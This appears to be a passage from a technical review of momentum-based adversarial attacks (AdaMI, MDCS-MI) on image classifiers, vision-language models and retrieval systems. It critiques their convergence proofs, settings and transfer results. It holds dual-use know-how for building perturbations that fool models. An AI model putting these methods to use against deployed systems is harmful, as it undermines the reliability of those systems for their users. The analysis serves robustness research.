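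AdaMI also changed the images more as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of the perturbed and clean images. Its FID was 34.6, compared with 30.3 for MI-FGSM, so part of its gain may come from larger perturbations.

### How MDCS forces the steps to shrink

AdaMI's running average can fall as well as rise, so a pixel's multiplier can still grow. Reddi and colleagues had identified this weakness in Adam in 2018 and proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the largest running average so far instead of the current one. MDCS, short for monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes, applies the same idea to sign attacks. In MDCS-MI, the version based on MI-FGSM, each iteration makes three updates:

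m ← β_t · m + ∇J(x) / ‖∇J(x)‖₁

dᵢ ← min(1/|mᵢ|, dᵢ)

xᵢ ← P(xᵢ + α_t · dᵢ · mᵢ)

J is the loss, m is the accumulated gradient and dᵢ is the multiplier for pixel value i. Apart from the limit set by the starting value of d, dᵢ is one divided by the largest |mᵢ| so far. A pixel therefore moves by the full α_t only when |mᵢ| is at its largest value so far. If |mᵢ| has fallen to a tenth of that value, the pixel moves a tenth as far.

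This treats pixels differently depending on whether their gradient keeps the same sign. If it does, the pixel's momentum keeps growing while β_t is close to 1, so every step is full-sized, as in MI-FGSM. If the gradient reverses, the momentum shrinks towards zero and the pixel's steps get smaller before it changes direction, whereas MI-FGSM would keep taking full-sized steps until the momentum changed sign.

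The printed formula for the projection also rescales the image before clipping it. Weighting each pixel separately does not change which point in a box is nearest, so ordinary clipping is enough.

### The convergence theorem and its proof

The theorem in *The Power of Decaying Steps* assumes that J is concave throughout the allowed box and that the L1 norm of its gradient never exceeds some number M. The step size must be α_t = c/√t, and the momentum weight must be β_t = βλ^(t−1), with β and λ between 0 and 1. If x* is the best point in the box and x̄_T is the average of the first T iterates, then

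J(x*) − J(x̄_T) ≤ O(1/√T)

To halve the guaranteed gap, the attack needs four times as many iterations.

The proof tracks the squared distance from the iterate to x*, with each coordinate weighted by 1/dᵢ. Projection cannot increase this distance. Expanding the square for one update gives the old distance, a term for the size of the step, and a term for how well the momentum points towards x*. The last term splits into one part from the new gradient and one from the old momentum. Because J is concave, the gradient part bounds the gap J(x*) − J(x_t).

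Adding these inequalities over T iterations leaves three totals:

- The distance terms have weights 1/(α_t dᵢ). Because these weights never fall, the terms combine into a sum of order √T.
- The step terms are proportional to 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T.
- The old-momentum terms stay below a constant, because β_t falls geometrically.

Dividing by T gives the rate for the average loss gap. Because the loss is concave, the loss at the average iterate is at least the average of the iterates' losses, so the same rate bounds its loss gap.

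MDCS is needed for the first total. With sign steps, the weights rise and fall with the momentum, so the terms need not combine in this way and their sum could grow in proportion to T. The preprint of *The Power of Decaying Steps* omits the division by T in the third total, which would leave a constant error however long the attack ran. The supplement to the conference version includes the division.

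### Why the theorem says little about the experiments

The theorem's least plausible assumption is that the loss is concave. *The Power of Decaying Steps* justifies this by noting that a successful adversarial example lies close to the clean image and has a higher loss. But a function can rise while curving upwards, as cross-entropy often does. A ReLU network such as ResNet-50 divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its class scores are linear in the pixel values. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss is convex within each region and can curve downwards only where regions meet.

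Also, the guarantee covers the average of the iterates, but the algorithm returns the last one. On a concave function, averaging can cancel oscillations that still affect the last iterate.

The experiments used a constant step of α = γε/T, with T = 10 and a tuned multiplier γ, instead of a step that falls as 1/√t. The argument for convergence as T grows fails for this choice. With a constant step, the total of the distance terms divided by T is proportional to 1/(αT), which here equals 1/(γε) and does not depend on T. A constant step proportional to 1/√T would have kept the convergence rate.

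With β = λ = 0.999, momentum formally meets the theorem's condition, but the weight β_t is still 0.99 at the tenth iteration, so the attack barely discounts past gradients. These values also make the guarantee extremely weak. The proof bounds the length of m by 1 + β/(1 − λ), which is 1,000. Concavity alone bounds the loss gap anywhere in the box by 2εM. For a 224×224 image, even with the best choice of c, the theorem improves on this bound only after about 6 × 10¹⁴ iterations. A sharper proof might give better constants, but this one cannot explain the attack's behavior over ten iterations.

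### The starting value of the multiplier

The published algorithm starts every dᵢ at 1, which conflicts with its normalisation. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. After division by the L1 norm, the absolute gradient entries average about 0.000007, and after ten iterations the accumulated entries average at most about 0.00007. So 1/|mᵢ| is typically above 10,000, min(1/|mᵢ|, 1) is 1, and the multiplier never changes. The attack then takes plain momentum steps that are far too small. With ε = 16/255 and γ = 4, pixel values would move by an average of about 0.002 of a colour level over the whole run, and rounding would erase the change.

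MDCS-MI fooled the surrogate on every image, which an attack like that could not have done, so the experiments must have used something else. They may have used the scaling suggested earlier for NI-FGSM, which divides each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum. Entries would then average 1 in absolute value, and a starting value of 1 would make sense. That starting value would also affect the attack, because a pixel whose momentum never exceeded 1 would take smaller steps than the rest from the start. Alternatively, the experiments may have used a much larger starting value, which would make the first update an ordinary sign step.

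The two versions are different attacks and could give different results. Anyone reimplementing MDCS should take the normalisation and the starting value from the released code instead of the printed algorithm.

### Transfer results for MDCS

The motivating experiment used ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, Inception-v3 as the target model and ε = 16/255. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1 percent with two iterations to 15.5 percent with twenty. *The Power of Decaying Steps* attributes the fall to overshooting or oscillation around the optimum. MI-FGSM's success rate also fell with more iterations, while MDCS-MI's was more stable.

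The main comparison used 1,000 images and ten iterations. MEF and OPS are much stronger base attacks than MI-FGSM. MEF averages gradients over sampled points near the image to find flat regions of high loss, and OPS averages them over many random transformations and perturbations of the image.

| Judged model | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI | MEF | MDCS-MEF | OPS | MDCS-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.4% | 67.2% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
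| MobileNet-v2 | 53.1% | 60.3% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 36.3% | 41.3% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| ViT-B | 12.5% | 13.4% | 65.3% | 58.7% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| PiT-B | 23.1% | 23.3% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| Visformer-S | 26.6% | 30.8% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

MDCS improved MI-FGSM on all six models, by 4.2 points on average, but it helped least on the two vision transformers, ViT-B and PiT-B. With MEF, it lowered success on ViT-B by 6.6 points and on PiT-B by 2.3. These losses outweighed the gains elsewhere, and the average fell by 0.2 points. OPS, which had little room left to improve, gained 0.9 points on average.

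MDCS worked somewhat better for MEF with other surrogates. The average gain was about 2.3 points with VGG-16 and 1.1 with ViT-B. For MI-FGSM, the gains were 1.6 and 4.6 points. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MDCS raised MI-FGSM's success against eight defences by an average of 1.3 points, but lowered it against one of them. The choice of base attack mattered far more than MDCS. On Inception-v3, replacing MI-FGSM with OPS added almost 62 points.

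The gains were more uniform in image-text retrieval, where a model must find the caption for an image, or the reverse. An attack succeeds when the right match no longer ranks first. Three existing attacks, SGA, DRA and SA-AET, perturb both the image and the text, and use PGD for the image. The tests measured transfer between four models on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, with ε = 8/255 and ten steps of ε/4. For caption retrieval, MDCS improved all three attacks on all 12 pairs of models. The average gains were 4.8 points for both SGA and DRA, and 4.4 for SA-AET. The largest gain for SA-AET was from 25.18 to 33.40 percent.

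These base attacks had no momentum, but every published version of the MDCS algorithm includes it. If the retrieval versions also used momentum, some of the gain could come from it instead of the decreasing multiplier.

### The step multiplier

The value of γ came from a grid search between 2 and 4, while MI-FGSM kept its standard step of ε/T. A pixel with a steady gradient therefore moves two to four times as fast under MDCS-MI. It reaches its limit within three to five iterations, leaving several to reverse direction or make up lost distance, whereas under MI-FGSM it needs all T iterations to reach the limit.

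A sweep of γ from 0.25 to 10 suggests that this matters. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, the success rate rose with γ and levelled off above 2. *The Power of Decaying Steps* reports a plateau near 47 percent in its text, but the scale of its plot runs only from about 36 to 42 percent, which fits the 41.3 percent in the main results. MI-FGSM scored 36.3 percent on the same pair. If the plot is right, MDCS-MI with a small γ was hardly better than MI-FGSM, and most of its five-point lead appeared only as the steps grew.

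The perturbations in this sweep were also large, with L2 norms of about 21 to 23. For 224×224 images, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.86ε to 0.95ε per pixel value. The earlier noise calculation gave 0.74ε for MI-FGSM, but the published results do not include a measured L2 norm for that method, so the actual difference is unknown.

The missing control is MI-FGSM with the same tuning, using projected sign steps of γε/T and searching γ over the same range. Zhang and colleagues had found that larger steps helped several momentum attacks, but they tried only up to 1.2 times the usual size. Until someone runs that control, we cannot attribute all five points to the decreasing multiplier, which may account for only a small part of them.

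### Should better convergence improve transfer?

A better optimiser should help most when the attack is judged on the model it optimises against. AdaMI and MDCS-MI were both tested this way on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. The attacks perturbed the image using the vision-language model's own visual encoder. The table shows how often each model still answered correctly, so lower is better for the attacker. In the second and fourth rows, the question also included text that a separate program had read from the image.

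| Model and input | Before attack | MI-FGSM | AdaMI | MDCS-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 20.9% | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5% | 37.2% | 33.4% | 35.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 26.0% | 21.5% | 22.8% |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9% | 31.6% | 24.5% | 27.0% |

AdaMI lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.1 points more than MI-FGSM did, which is more than it usually gained in transfer. It also did better than MDCS-MI in all four cases, even though only MDCS rules out a growing multiplier. The baseline results in the two papers are identical, so the settings were probably the same.

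The case for convergence is much weaker for transfer. The experiments with AdaMI included Auto-PGD, which shrinks its steps when progress stalls but was not designed for transfer. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, Auto-PGD had an average success rate of 13.2 percent on seven other models, including two defended ones. I-FGSM, which takes constant sign steps, reached 13.9 percent, and MI-FGSM reached 27.0 percent. Shrinking the step on its own therefore did not help, while adding momentum with a constant step nearly doubled the success rate.

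The fall in I-FGSM's transfer rate from 37.1 to 15.5 percent is more likely due to overfitting to the surrogate than to a failure to converge. At ten iterations the attack still fooled the surrogate on 99.7 percent of images, but its transfer rate had already fallen to 18.5 percent. The supplement to *The Power of Decaying Steps* compares the loss on the surrogate with the loss on another model and also attributes the pattern to overfitting. If that is right, a faster optimiser could make the problem worse. Longer runs of I-FGSM may also end with smaller perturbations.

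MDCS could still reduce overfitting by slowing pixels whose momentum has weakened, rather than by converging. This gives less weight to directions in which successive gradients are inconsistent, which may be the directions most specific to the surrogate. Separating this effect from optimisation would require comparing MI-FGSM and MDCS-MI at equal surrogate loss and equal perturbation size.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* acknowledges that AdaMI's gains are marginal in some cases. It notes that transfer depends on the loss function and the character of the perturbation as well as the optimiser, and describes AdaMI as particularly suited to white-box attacks.
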